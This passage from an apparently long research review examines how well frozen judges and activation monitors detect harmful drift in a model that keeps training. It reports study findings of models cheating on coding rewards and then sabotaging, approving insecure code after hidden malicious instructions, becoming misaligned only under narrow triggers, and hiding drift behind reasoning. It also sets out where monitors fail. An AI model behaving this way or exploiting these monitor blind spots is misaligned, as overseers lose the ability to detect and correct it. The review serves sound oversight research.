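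The judges also understated the accuracy of models better than themselves, because a judge working this way gives no credit for a correct answer to a question it got wrong. A frozen supervisor could make the same mistake with a student that has surpassed it, raising more false alarms as the student improves.

In Goel and colleagues' experiment, nine judge models marked free-text answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose multiple-choice answers resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy (the remaining correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across 39 models). For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

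Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who favour candidates like themselves. But a judge with no such preference would produce the same pattern if it accepted the mistakes it shares with similar models, so the experiment does not distinguish favouritism from shared error.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) comes closer to isolating favouritism by comparing how much support different judges gave the same family's answers. Every family tested received between 3.4 and 8.4 points more support from its own family's judge, and the effect remained after adjusting for measured quality. Also adjusting for how probable the text was under the judge model reduced the estimate by 61%. This suggests that familiarity with the text accounts for much of the effect, although the comparison does not establish cause.

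If a frozen judge favours familiar text, it may overstate harmful drift by flagging the student more often as the student's style moves away from the original model's, even if quality stays the same. Errors that the judge shares with the student could have the opposite effect, because the judge fails to flag them. Rewriting answers in a neutral style before judging might reduce the favouritism, but it wouldn't remove shared factual errors.

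Changing the kind of judge may not remove shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language-model judges with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The study checked the verdicts of all five against human ratings on the same 5,003 rubric items, which covered material such as chemistry answers, health advice and essays. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated the error, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same vendors also repeated these errors.

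Some of the errors may lie in the human ratings. On all seven sets of items with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the people. On six of the seven, Jev and every language model also gave lower average scores than the people did, which Rao and Callison-Burch say unstated rating conventions could explain. A judge's most confident errors are also a likely place to find mistaken labels. The two kinds of judge are more alike than they look, because the Decider is a retrained version of the language model Qwen3.8-27B.

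### When a model judges its own work

A checkpoint that supervises its own later version judges the work of a model close to itself. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are lenient in this position. Ten models rated the same actions either in a fresh conversation, where the action came from the user, or in one where it appeared as the model's own earlier output.

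In one test, a model rated software patches that it had written. Given one patch that passed the tests and one that failed, it rated the passing patch higher 99% of the time in a fresh conversation. The figure fell to 92% when the model rated the patch one turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply, mostly because it gave failing patches higher ratings. In another setting, a model became five times as likely to approve insecure code that it had written after reading malicious instructions hidden in the files. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently help.

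Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference to its rating. The rating depended instead on where the code appeared in the conversation, and this effect was strongest when the model had actually written the code. A frozen supervisor that reads the student's output in a new conversation should therefore avoid most of this bias. The bias could return if a developer, to save computation, asked the supervisor a follow-up question inside the student's transcript. If training works like rating in this respect, the "Naive_Explorer" label in *Consent-Based RL* would matter less than the record's position in the conversation.

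A developer who tested the supervisor only on ready-made examples could miss this bias. Claude Sonnet 4 kept its 99% score on another model's patches even when the format presented them as its own. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in long, realistic work is unknown.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured a related failure in 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. Tsui placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, and recorded how often the model still reached the right result. The blind spot, in Tsui's sense, is the relative shortfall:

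blind spot = 1 − (success when the mistake is in the model's answer) ÷ (success when it is in the user's message)

The average shortfall was 64.5%. With a shortfall of that size, a model that recovered from 80% of mistakes in the user's message would recover from about 28% of the same mistakes in its own answer. Tsui planted these mistakes, so the figure does not measure how often models miss mistakes they made themselves.

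Adding the word "Wait" after a planted mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models usually had the knowledge to correct these mistakes. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also reports steady gains when reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 revise their answers, so this weakness may matter less in current systems.

A smaller result in Tsui's study is more relevant to frozen supervisors. Tsui also collected errors in mathematics and factual claims that models had made on their own and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A judge told to look for mistakes might do better, because Tsui didn't ask the models for a verdict in the basic set-up. The result still suggests that a fresh conversation removes a model's leniency towards its own errors but doesn't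 give it knowledge it lacks.

### Nine judges, about two votes

A developer who worries about one judge's blind spots might add judges from other companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information such a panel provides. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer from 100 people counted as correct.

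For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is:

n = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges had 2.18 effective votes. Two further sets of language questions gave 2.35 and 2.48, and a test of preferences between pairs of answers gave 1.99. By the formula, adding more such judges at a correlation of 0.391 can never raise the number of effective votes above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

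The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items in the main test, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. If the judges had made errors at the same individual rates but independently, the majority would have been right on about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so a unanimous panel is much weaker evidence than it appears.

Using judges from different model families only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, which was 0.39 on average, compared with about 0.44 for two models from the same family. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. Having the judges reason step by step raised the average to 0.46. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) similarly reports that mixing families does not make errors independent when all the judges receive the same prompt.

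Kohli counts a model's answer as an error when it differs from the human majority's, often on sentences about which people themselves disagree. Some of the shared errors may be differences of convention. But the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that panels of people have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on these datasets, so people also share errors, but less than the models do.

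Panels can do better when their members make different errors, as Hu and colleagues' panel of five dissimilar verifiers did. To find such judges, a developer has to measure their errors on relevant examples.

### From finished models to a drifting student

These studies show that models share many errors, but not that a checkpoint will miss most of the harmful changes in its own later version. Most of them compare finished models from different developers. When Goel and colleagues measured how similarity rises with capability, they excluded pairs from the same developer because one model might be a retrained version of the other, just as a student is a retrained version of its frozen supervisor.

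Kim and colleagues' data include one pair of models that resembles a frozen supervisor and a learning student. A Llama 3.2 model that can read images appears to build on a text-only Llama 3.1 model, and when both were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But training a model to read images may barely affect what it knows about other subjects, and a student that learns from its daily work could change much more.

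Inherited errors also differ from drift, which introduces new faults that the checkpoint has not learned. Sharing an origin with the student makes the checkpoint miss a new fault only if the cause of the fault also keeps the checkpoint from flagging it. For example, if a checkpoint rates confident explanations too highly, further training might easily make the student overconfident, and the frozen checkpoint might rate the student's overconfident explanations highly.

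Questions with known answers mostly test knowledge, and a model that doesn't know the answer will struggle to spot the error. Harmful behaviour can be different, because a student may overbill a client and still recognise that overbilling is wrong. Its earlier checkpoint may recognise this too, so studies of exam questions could exaggerate the risk that a frozen supervisor misses harmful behaviour. Khullar and colleagues found some support for this. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

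Obvious leaks are an easy case, though. A student might instead learn to give advice that gradually makes users dependent on it. Judges would have no answer key for such advice, and several might share the same mistaken idea of what helps a user. None of these studies measures how often a checkpoint would accept such advice from a later checkpoint of the same model.

### What a direct test would need

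A direct test would continue training several copies of one checkpoint. Some copies would train on tasks that reward a known kind of harm, such as overbilling or flattery, and others on harmless tasks as a control. At intervals, researchers would collect outputs from every copy and establish which were harmful without relying on any of the judge models. They could use billing records, or people who do not know which version produced each output. The original checkpoint would then judge all the outputs in fresh conversations. Researchers would compare these outputs with ones from before the extra training to separate new faults from inherited ones.

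The researchers would also need a second judge, about as capable as the checkpoint but with a different origin, and a set of equally subtle faults from unrelated models. If both judges missed the student's new faults, the likely cause would be that they lacked information or that the faults were too subtle, and replacing the checkpoint would not help much. If only the checkpoint missed them, the more likely cause would be that it shares an origin with the student. The researchers could repeat the comparison as the student learned to see whether the coincident-failure ratio rose.

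Most of the work would be establishing which outputs are actually faulty. If the checkpoint misses 30% of the student's faults and 15% of the faults from unrelated models, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 120 faults from each source, for each kind of fault and each stage of learning. At a fault rate of 2%, finding 120 of the student's faults means examining about 6,000 of its outputs. Rewarding the harm more strongly would make it more common, so fewer outputs would need to be examined, but it might also produce cruder faults than ordinary drift does, which would make the checkpoint look better than it is.

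## Experiments in which a fixed judge watches a model being trained

Two experiments from 2026 carry out parts of such a test. In each, a fixed judge rated models as they were trained, and the researchers had some independent way to tell what had changed. Both judges were separate models, not earlier checkpoints of the student. The results seem to conflict, since one judge missed a large rise in errors while the other measured fairly small shifts in behaviour, except in one setting where it found almost nothing.

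### A judge without the answer key

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studied a system that companies use to save money. A cheap model answers every question, a judge checks the answers, and a stronger model replaces those the judge rejects. A developer can also train the cheap model on the replacements, hoping that it will need fewer of them. The cheap model is then a student that keeps learning under a fixed judge.

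The researchers used mathematics problems with known answers so that they could measure what the judge missed. The judge saw the problem and the student's working but not the answer key. A program compared each final answer with the key. The researchers used the result only for measurement, never for training or for deciding which answers to replace. The judge kept the same prompt and settings throughout.

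Before any training, GPT-4o-mini judged the answers of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. It missed 12% of the errors made by the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 55% of those made by a model with 14 billion. The miss rate levelled off among the three largest models (7 to 32 billion parameters). Rajput and colleagues attribute the higher miss rate on stronger models to their subtler errors. The judge and the Qwen models came from different companies, so it seems that a gap in ability can cause a judge to miss errors even when the models have no common origin.

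This experiment compared different models rather than following one model over time. The comparison makes it plausible that a student starts to make subtler errors as it improves through learning, but doesn't test this.

Part of the rise may also come from grading mistakes. The grading program marked 67 of the largest model's 300 answers wrong (22%), although models of that size usually solve more than 90% of GSM8K problems. If the program sometimes marked a correct answer wrong, the study would have counted a miss when the judge rightly accepted that answer. Such cases would make up a larger share of the recorded errors for strong models, because they make fewer real errors.

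Better judges caught far more errors. On the harder problems in MATH-500, GPT-4o-mini missed 42% of the errors of a 7-billion-parameter student, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini missed 5% to 9%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. At a miss rate of 5%, it would have rejected about 15% of the correct answers. These false rejections are expensive for a company that pays to replace each rejected answer, but they matter less for measuring drift, because GPT-4.1 was still much better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. Its rejection rate was about 80 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for correct ones, compared with a difference of at most 58 points for GPT-4o-mini.

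### A training loop that made the student worse

Rajput and colleagues then ran the full training loop with the 7-billion-parameter student and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In each round, the student answered new GSM8K problems, a teacher model corrected the answers that the judge rejected, and the researchers retrained the student from its original weights on all the corrections so far. On a separate set of problems, the judge's estimate of the error rate in the delivered answers stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

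When the researchers left the student untrained, the true error rate stayed near 13%, so the training caused the damage. They tried two students and three teachers, including one teacher from the same family as the students, and no student improved. Further rounds of training eventually broke the students' output format, after which nearly every answer was wrong. The damage came from training on corrections to the hardest problems, with no sign that the student had learned to exploit the judge.

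The flat 3% is not very surprising, because the delivered answers are the ones the judge has already accepted, plus the teacher's replacements. Asking the same judge about them mostly repeats its earlier verdicts. A supervisor watching for drift would do better to record the share of the student's original answers that it rejects. That share could rise as the student gets worse, provided the judge can detect some of the new errors. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against estimating a system's quality from outputs that have passed through its own filter, but weaker evidence that a fixed judge cannot notice a student getting worse.

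The true error rate may also be somewhat overstated, because a student with damaged formatting can reach the right answer and still fail an exact match with the key. Each result comes from a single training run, and another run might follow a different path from round to round, although Rajput and colleagues think the gap between 3% and the true rate is too large for such variation to explain.

### The predicted error floor

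Suppose the loop had worked and the student had improved. Rajput and colleagues predict that the errors in the delivered answers would still not have disappeared. Let q₀ be the student's error rate at the start and β₀ the judge's miss rate. The judge can see a share q₀(1 − β₀) of the answers to be wrong, and those are the only errors the teacher corrects. If training removes all of them and changes nothing else, the remaining error rate is:

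q₀ × β₀

If 40% of a student's answers start out wrong and the judge misses 30% of those errors, 12% of the answers will stay wrong after any number of rounds. Meanwhile, the judge rejects fewer and fewer answers, so the error rate it measures falls nearly to zero.

Training might also fix some errors that the judge cannot see, because a student that gets better at algebra in general will make fewer mistakes of every kind. If each visible error removed also removes γ invisible ones, the floor falls to:

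q₀β₀ − γq₀(1 − β₀)

In a different design, the developer also trains the student on the answers that the judge accepted, as though they were correct. This increases the error, because the training reinforces the errors that the judge cannot detect. *Consent-Based RL* resembles this design, because its student learns from the episodes that a frozen judge approves.

No real student model improved, so nobody has observed the floor in one. Rajput and colleagues tested it in a simulation in which a small program learns to sort inputs into ten classes and a judge approves every answer for inputs in one region. The program began with an error rate of 44%, and the judge missed 76% of those errors, so the predicted floor was an error rate of 33%.

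| What the student trains on | True error at the end | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 4.8% |
| Corrected answers | 25% | 4.6% |
| Corrected answers, plus accepted answers treated as correct | 30% | 4.5% |
| Everything, with a perfect judge | 0% | 0% |

The researchers acknowledge that the error was almost certain to reach some floor, because they built in a region where the student never received corrections. How far the error fell below the prediction is more informative. Learning from visible errors removed about a quarter of the invisible ones, but this simple program generalises easily, and a language model might generalise less. The simulated judge's blind spot also stayed in the same place, whereas a real judge's would move as the student's mistakes changed.

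The simulation also tested two remedies. The first used four judges with independent blind regions, any of which could reject an answer. This cut the miss rate from 76% to 40% and the final error from 25% to 14%, but required four judgements per answer. Four real judges would probably help less, since Kohli's panel of nine contained only about two independent votes. The second remedy was to check random answers against the truth and add the errors found to the training data. Auditing 40% of the answers reduced the final error only to 22%, because most of the audited answers were outside the blind region.

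Random audits are much better at measuring errors than at removing them. In the real training loop, a random sample of 100 delivered answers would have contained about 14 errors even when the system was at its best, while the judge's estimate implied three. Chance would almost never produce a difference that large. Rajput and colleagues recommend auditing a small random sample regularly, and say that nothing computed through the judge can replace these audits.

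It is uncertain how far these results apply to harmful drift. The students and most of the judges are much less capable than current models. The faults are also wrong answers to mathematics problems, and a judge that cannot follow a proof may still recognise a threat or a lie.

### Known doses of harmful advice

Kaplan tested a fixed judge on an easier task, using two small open models as students. Qwen3.5-9B can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B does not. Kaplan trained versions of each on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so any difference from a version trained only on correct advice came from the harmful answers.

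Kaplan then asked the models about other matters, such as whether they would take more access or resources than a task needed. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, labelled each reply acceptable or unacceptable, and its labels were not used in training. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable replies on self-interest, compared with the version trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
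|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | Not trained |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not trained |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The results in the last two columns fit Kaplan's argument about cancelling errors. The judge could detect shifts as small as roughly 3 to 11 points, and the drift it measured grew steadily with the share of harmful training data. With the model's reasoning on, the judge detected nothing until that share reached 90%. At 75%, Kaplan could rule out a change of more than about 3 points with reasoning on, but the same weights scored 30 points worse with reasoning off. On medical questions it had not seen in training, the 75% model gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% of the time with it off.

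The reasoning kept this drift out of the answers, so a better judge would not have found it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which rated the same replies on a scale from 1 to 7, also found almost no difference at 75%. In a separate run, only 256 tokens of reasoning (a paragraph or two), often too few for the model to finish, cut the drift at 75% from 21 points to 5. Even meaningless filler in place of the reasoning seemed to hide some of the drift, though Kaplan is less sure of that.

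The model does not seem to have been concealing bad intentions. Unacceptable reasoning led to an acceptable answer in fewer than 2% of replies. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers when it answers directly. Reasoning may also allow the original safety training to take effect again. Scores near the top of the scale also leave less room for differences, but this can't account for a 30-point gap. Nobody has shown whether reasoning hides drift this well in larger models.

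If a developer always runs the student with reasoning on, the judge's reading at 75% fairly describes how the student behaves. The reading becomes misleading when someone switches the reasoning off or shortens it to save money. A supervisor should therefore test the student in every configuration that its operators might use.

Kaplan says the judge comes from a different model family than both students, but the judge and the Llama student both belong to Meta's Llama 3 series. The judge still measured a 31-point drop in that student. A related judge can evidently detect a large and fairly obvious change, which fits the earlier suggestion that tests of knowledge may exaggerate the danger of a judge and student sharing an origin.

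Kaplan also reports a preliminary run that covered seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the score for self-interest fell by about 18. A supervisor that reports only an average could miss drift that its judge had detected.

The measured drift also depends on the baseline. Training on correct advice alone made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests, by 19 points for Llama and 31 for Qwen without reasoning. Kaplan had not planned this comparison and treats it as exploratory. Measuring drift from the version trained on correct advice isolates the effect of harmful data, but it leaves out any damage that ordinary training does. Someone supervising a student that keeps learning while it works wants to know about both, so they also need the original model as a baseline.

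Kaplan also put harmful medical exchanges into the conversation instead of the training data, which is closer to learning within a session. Qwen's replies to the self-interest questions did not get measurably worse with 100 of these exchanges in the context, written as if Qwen had given the harmful answers itself. But it left 55 of 790 test questions unanswered because it reasoned until it ran out of space, compared with none when the exchanges were correct. Counting unfinished replies, which requires no judge, revealed a change that the judge's verdicts did not show.

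### Faults that appear only in certain settings

Other experiments have found drift that depends on the kind of task. Kaplan summarises one by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which a model learned to get rewards by cheating on realistic coding tasks and then began to misbehave more widely, including by sabotage. After further safety training on chat-like prompts, the model looked well behaved in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks instead of answering questions. A fixed judge that read only chat transcripts would have missed the remaining misbehaviour.

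In that experiment, between 40% and 80% of the misaligned responses consisted of misaligned reasoning followed by an acceptable answer, so a judge that read the reasoning would have had much more evidence of misalignment than one that read only the answers. Reading the reasoning would have added almost nothing in Kaplan's experiment, because the reasoning there was about as acceptable as the answers.

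The trigger can be narrower than a type of task. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers on the eight-question misalignment test mentioned earlier. When the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

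The effect was larger with computer code. After the researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When they told the model to format its answers as Python, it gave misaligned answers 22% of the time, even though only 20% of the mixture was insecure code. In another experiment, they trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good conduct. This could make the models pass the standard test, but prompts that resembled code still brought out the misbehaviour.

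These models were deliberately trained to have such faults, which could be much rarer in everyday use. But any frozen set of tests has the same problem, because whoever writes it before the student starts learning cannot include cues from material the student has not yet seen. A supervisor could instead generate new questions from the student's recent training data and put them to both the student and the saved original for comparison. A student that had just learned from recipes, for example, would get questions about food.

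### Harm that is hard to see in the training data

A supervisor could also inspect the student's training data, as the judge in *Consent-Based RL* does, and block anything harmful before the student trains on it. Inspecting the data catches a poisoned recipe more reliably than asking the student a question about road trips. It is less effective when harmless-looking data make the student harmful.

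*DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a large difference between the two. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B to decide whether a question about groups of people requires recognising a real difference between them. For instance, a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic to run its religious education, but a company may not consider ethnicity when hiring a software engineer. The teacher, a larger model called DeepSeek-Chat, wrote a short explanation of each correct answer, and the student trained on these explanations.

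The student's accuracy rose from 39% to about 68%, but its explanations became more harmful. In one case, the original model politely gave the wrong answer, while the student gave the right answer and added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. A judge found the student's explanation more harmful than the original model's on 435 of 1,624 test prompts (26.8%). It found the same kinds of harm in the teacher's explanations on only 2.0% of prompts. Someone who inspected the training data might therefore reasonably have expected a safe student.

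The true difference may be smaller, because DeepSeek-Chat was both teacher and judge and may have rated its own explanations leniently. People who checked 200 examples mostly agreed with its ratings. About 85% of the cases it flagged were harmful, and it caught about 80% of the harmful ones. Around two thirds of the 435 cases were severe, a category that includes failing to point out a harmful assumption that the original model had identified. A student model could learn this kind of omission from examples that contain nothing objectionable.

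The judge in this study could compare each explanation with the original model's and was given the correct answer, two advantages that a supervisor may lack. When Pan and colleagues gave the audit predicted answers instead of correct ones, the share of harmful cases it caught fell from 81% to 69%, and it raised 187 more false alarms. Without the correct answer, a judge can misclassify a justified mention of a group as prejudice.

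The teacher then wrote safer explanations for the cases the judge had flagged, and the student trained on those explanations. The number of harmful cases fell from 435 to 119, which shows that a judge can help repair drift as well as detect it. But as the paper describes the procedure, the flagged cases came from the same test prompts used to measure the improvement, so the repair may work less well on new questions.

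### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is a more extreme case, in which a student model acquires a trait from data with no visible connection to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and train the student on the rest. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

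*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) lists misalignment among the traits a student can inherit from carefully filtered data, and demonstrates the effect on seven new tasks. Students can also inherit traits from useful data. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) had teachers biased towards a favourite animal write solutions to GSM8K problems. They removed wrong answers and any mention of the animal, but some students still acquired the preference along with the mathematics.

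In Cloud and colleagues' theory, this happens because the teacher and the student start with identical weights. If the teacher's weights then shift a little as it acquires a trait, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs, even on an unrelated subject, moves the student's weights in a direction that partly matches that shift. The student therefore picks up other effects of the shift, including the trait.

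*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested small models whose training history is public and found that transfer between different models is possible but usually much weaker. The theory had suggested that transfer would not occur between models with different starting points. The table shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal rose above that of every control student, and the typical increase in those cases.

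| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), transfer can also occur between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects. Using a teacher from another family therefore lowers the risk but does not remove it.

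A judge that reads training examples one at a time would have little chance of finding the trait. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept only how often each number appeared. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo models. Where frequencies carry the trait, no single example contains it, so a supervisor would have to compare the statistics of the whole dataset with those of data from an unbiased model.

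Researchers disagree about how often subliminal learning happens in ordinary training. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and only at certain settings. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found it only with LoRA. But Tang and colleagues produced it in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters while training all of its weights, so LoRA is not necessary. Most of this evidence concerns whether small models pick up a teacher's favourite animal, and researchers chose the teacher's bias themselves.

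The effect can also be hard to detect by testing the student. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen model named the wolf in 50% of its answers with the standing instructions used in training and in 13% without them. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that preferences could rise sharply during training and then fall again, so a check at the end would miss them, though more frequent checks would help. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can acquire a related trait, such as a preference for a similar colour, more strongly than the teacher's own trait, so a test for the teacher's exact trait could understate the change.

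These results expose a weakness in the approval step of *Consent-Based RL*. The training episodes come from the student or from a throwaway explorer model, and hidden transfer is strongest when the explorer is a copy of the student. The frozen judge could correctly find nothing wrong with any episode and approve them all, and the student could still inherit a trait from the model that produced them. The post proposes a test that compares the traits the judge predicts with those the student acquires. This would be a useful check if it also looked for traits the judge did not predict.

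Inspecting data and testing behaviour have different weaknesses. Someone reading the training data would notice poison in a recipe, which testing with the standard questions did not reveal. If the data were lists of numbers that taught the model to love cats, no reader would notice, but a single question about favourite animals might reveal it. A supervisor that does both should catch more than one that does either alone.

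Yanagisawa and colleagues also used the frozen original in a way that requires no judgement about harm. Early in training, they penalised the student for moving away from the original model's distribution of answers, then gradually removed the penalty. Averaged over five models, the increase in the unwanted preference fell from 3.3 points to 0.9, while the gain in mathematics fell only from 23.0 points to 22.2. Applying the penalty late in training worked less well. The method slows any change, good or bad, so it is better suited to a student learning a narrow task than to one meant to keep developing for months.

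### Why the studies reach different results

Much of the disagreement between Rajput's and Kaplan's studies comes from the type of fault each judge had to find. To find an error in a mathematical solution, a judge has to work through the problem, and a subtle slip looks much like correct reasoning. Kaplan's judge only had to tell whether a reply accepted or declined an offer of more power, and it agreed with reviewers on 96% of the replies that took a clear position. Some harmful drift is similarly easy to recognise, but a padded invoice or a slightly wrong dose of medicine is closer to a mathematical error. Kaplan's judge missed 23% of answers known to contain harmful medical advice.

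The gap in ability between judge and student also differed. Kaplan's judge had about eight times as many parameters as the students, while GPT-4o-mini was a cheap model judging students that approached or perhaps matched its ability. The type of fault cannot explain the whole difference in results, because better judges cut the miss rate from 42% to below 10% on the same student and mathematics problems. A frozen checkpoint starts as able as its student and falls behind as the student learns, so in this respect it resembles GPT-4o-mini more than Kaplan's judge.

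A more capable judge doesn't help if the fault never appears in what the judge is shown. This explains Kaplan's result at 75% harmful data, as well as the results of MacDiarmid and colleagues' chat tests and Dubiński and colleagues' standard questions. A better judge would not have helped in any of these cases, but switching off the reasoning or rewording a question easily revealed the problem.

A judge can have a large blind spot before the student has learned anything from its verdicts, so feedback from the judge to the student explains only part of the problem. Kaplan's experiment had no such feedback. In the mathematics loop, the judge chose which answers the student would train on, but the miss rates of 12% to 55% came from tests before any training, so feedback cannot have caused them. The experiments on overoptimisation showed that feedback can add to the problem.

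Kaplan did not test a student's own earlier checkpoint as the judge. The existing data would make this easy to do, because Kaplan kept the replies and offers most of them to other researchers. The unmodified Qwen3.5-9B could rate the replies of its harmfully trained versions, and researchers could compare its ratings with those the two outside judges gave the same replies.

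## Experiments with fixed monitors of a model's internal activity

A fault that doesn't show in the student's answers may still affect its internal activity, and Kaplan suggests looking there when the student may recognise a test. As a language model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A monitor can read these activations before the student starts its answer.

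### How a monitor reads a trait

Much of this work builds on persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, explains, researchers compare responses that show the trait with responses that do not. They average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other:

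v = (average with the trait) − (average without it)

The vector v gives the direction in which the activity changes when the trait appears. To track drift, an evaluator can give the same prompts to the original and the current student and measure how far the average activity has moved in that direction:

movement = (current average − original average) · v ÷ |v|

Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, instead of the thousands in a real model. If responses with the trait average (3, 1) and responses without it average (1, 1), v points along the first number. A student whose average goes from (1.2, 1) to (1.8, 2.5) has moved 0.6 towards the trait. The larger change in the second number doesn't count, because that number averages 1 with or without the trait.

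If the evaluator extracts v from the original model and never changes it, v acts as a frozen supervisor.

### A monitor for emergent misalignment

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor of this kind in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Emergent misalignment is the effect, described earlier, in which narrow misbehaviour learned in training spreads to unrelated conversations.

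The monitor tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, sycophancy, confidence and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). For each trait, the researchers wrote five instructions that encourage it and five that oppose it. They combined each instruction with 30 questions, which gave 150 readings on each side, and subtracted one side's average from the other's as above. Every ten training steps, they gave the student 115 everyday prompts and recorded how far its activity had moved along each direction.

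The researchers had to calibrate the monitor because its seven measurements of movement do not by themselves show whether a student has become dangerous. They trained four open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on four datasets: insecure code, harmful medical advice, a mixture with a few harmful requests that the model obeys, and ordinary mathematics. At each of 624 checkpoints, GPT-4o judged how often the student gave misaligned answers on Betley and colleagues' test. They then trained a random forest, a standard statistical method, to predict that rate from the seven measurements. The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

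The researchers tested the monitor on three new datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. The number sequences turned out to be harmless to these models. The monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%). Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so these 468 provide less evidence than 468 independent checkpoints would. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate, adjusted for this similarity, is 0.4% to 3.6%.

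The monitor rarely gave advance warning. In 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the student crossed the 6% threshold four times, at the same checkpoint 16 times, and later four times. Its main advantage is that each check takes little work, because the student doesn't have to write answers and nobody has to judge them. Nghiem and colleagues recommend using it to decide when to run a full behavioural test.

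The miss rate also depends on what counted as dangerous, because the monitor learned to predict a judge's verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified all 36 runs the same way as GPT-4o, but two judges can miss the same harm. A student like Dubiński and colleagues' fish-recipe model, which passed the standard questions, would have been labeled safe, so flagging it would have counted as a false alarm. These results show that internal activity can predict a judge's findings with little compute, but not that it reveals harm the judge misses.

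### Why the size of the movement is not enough

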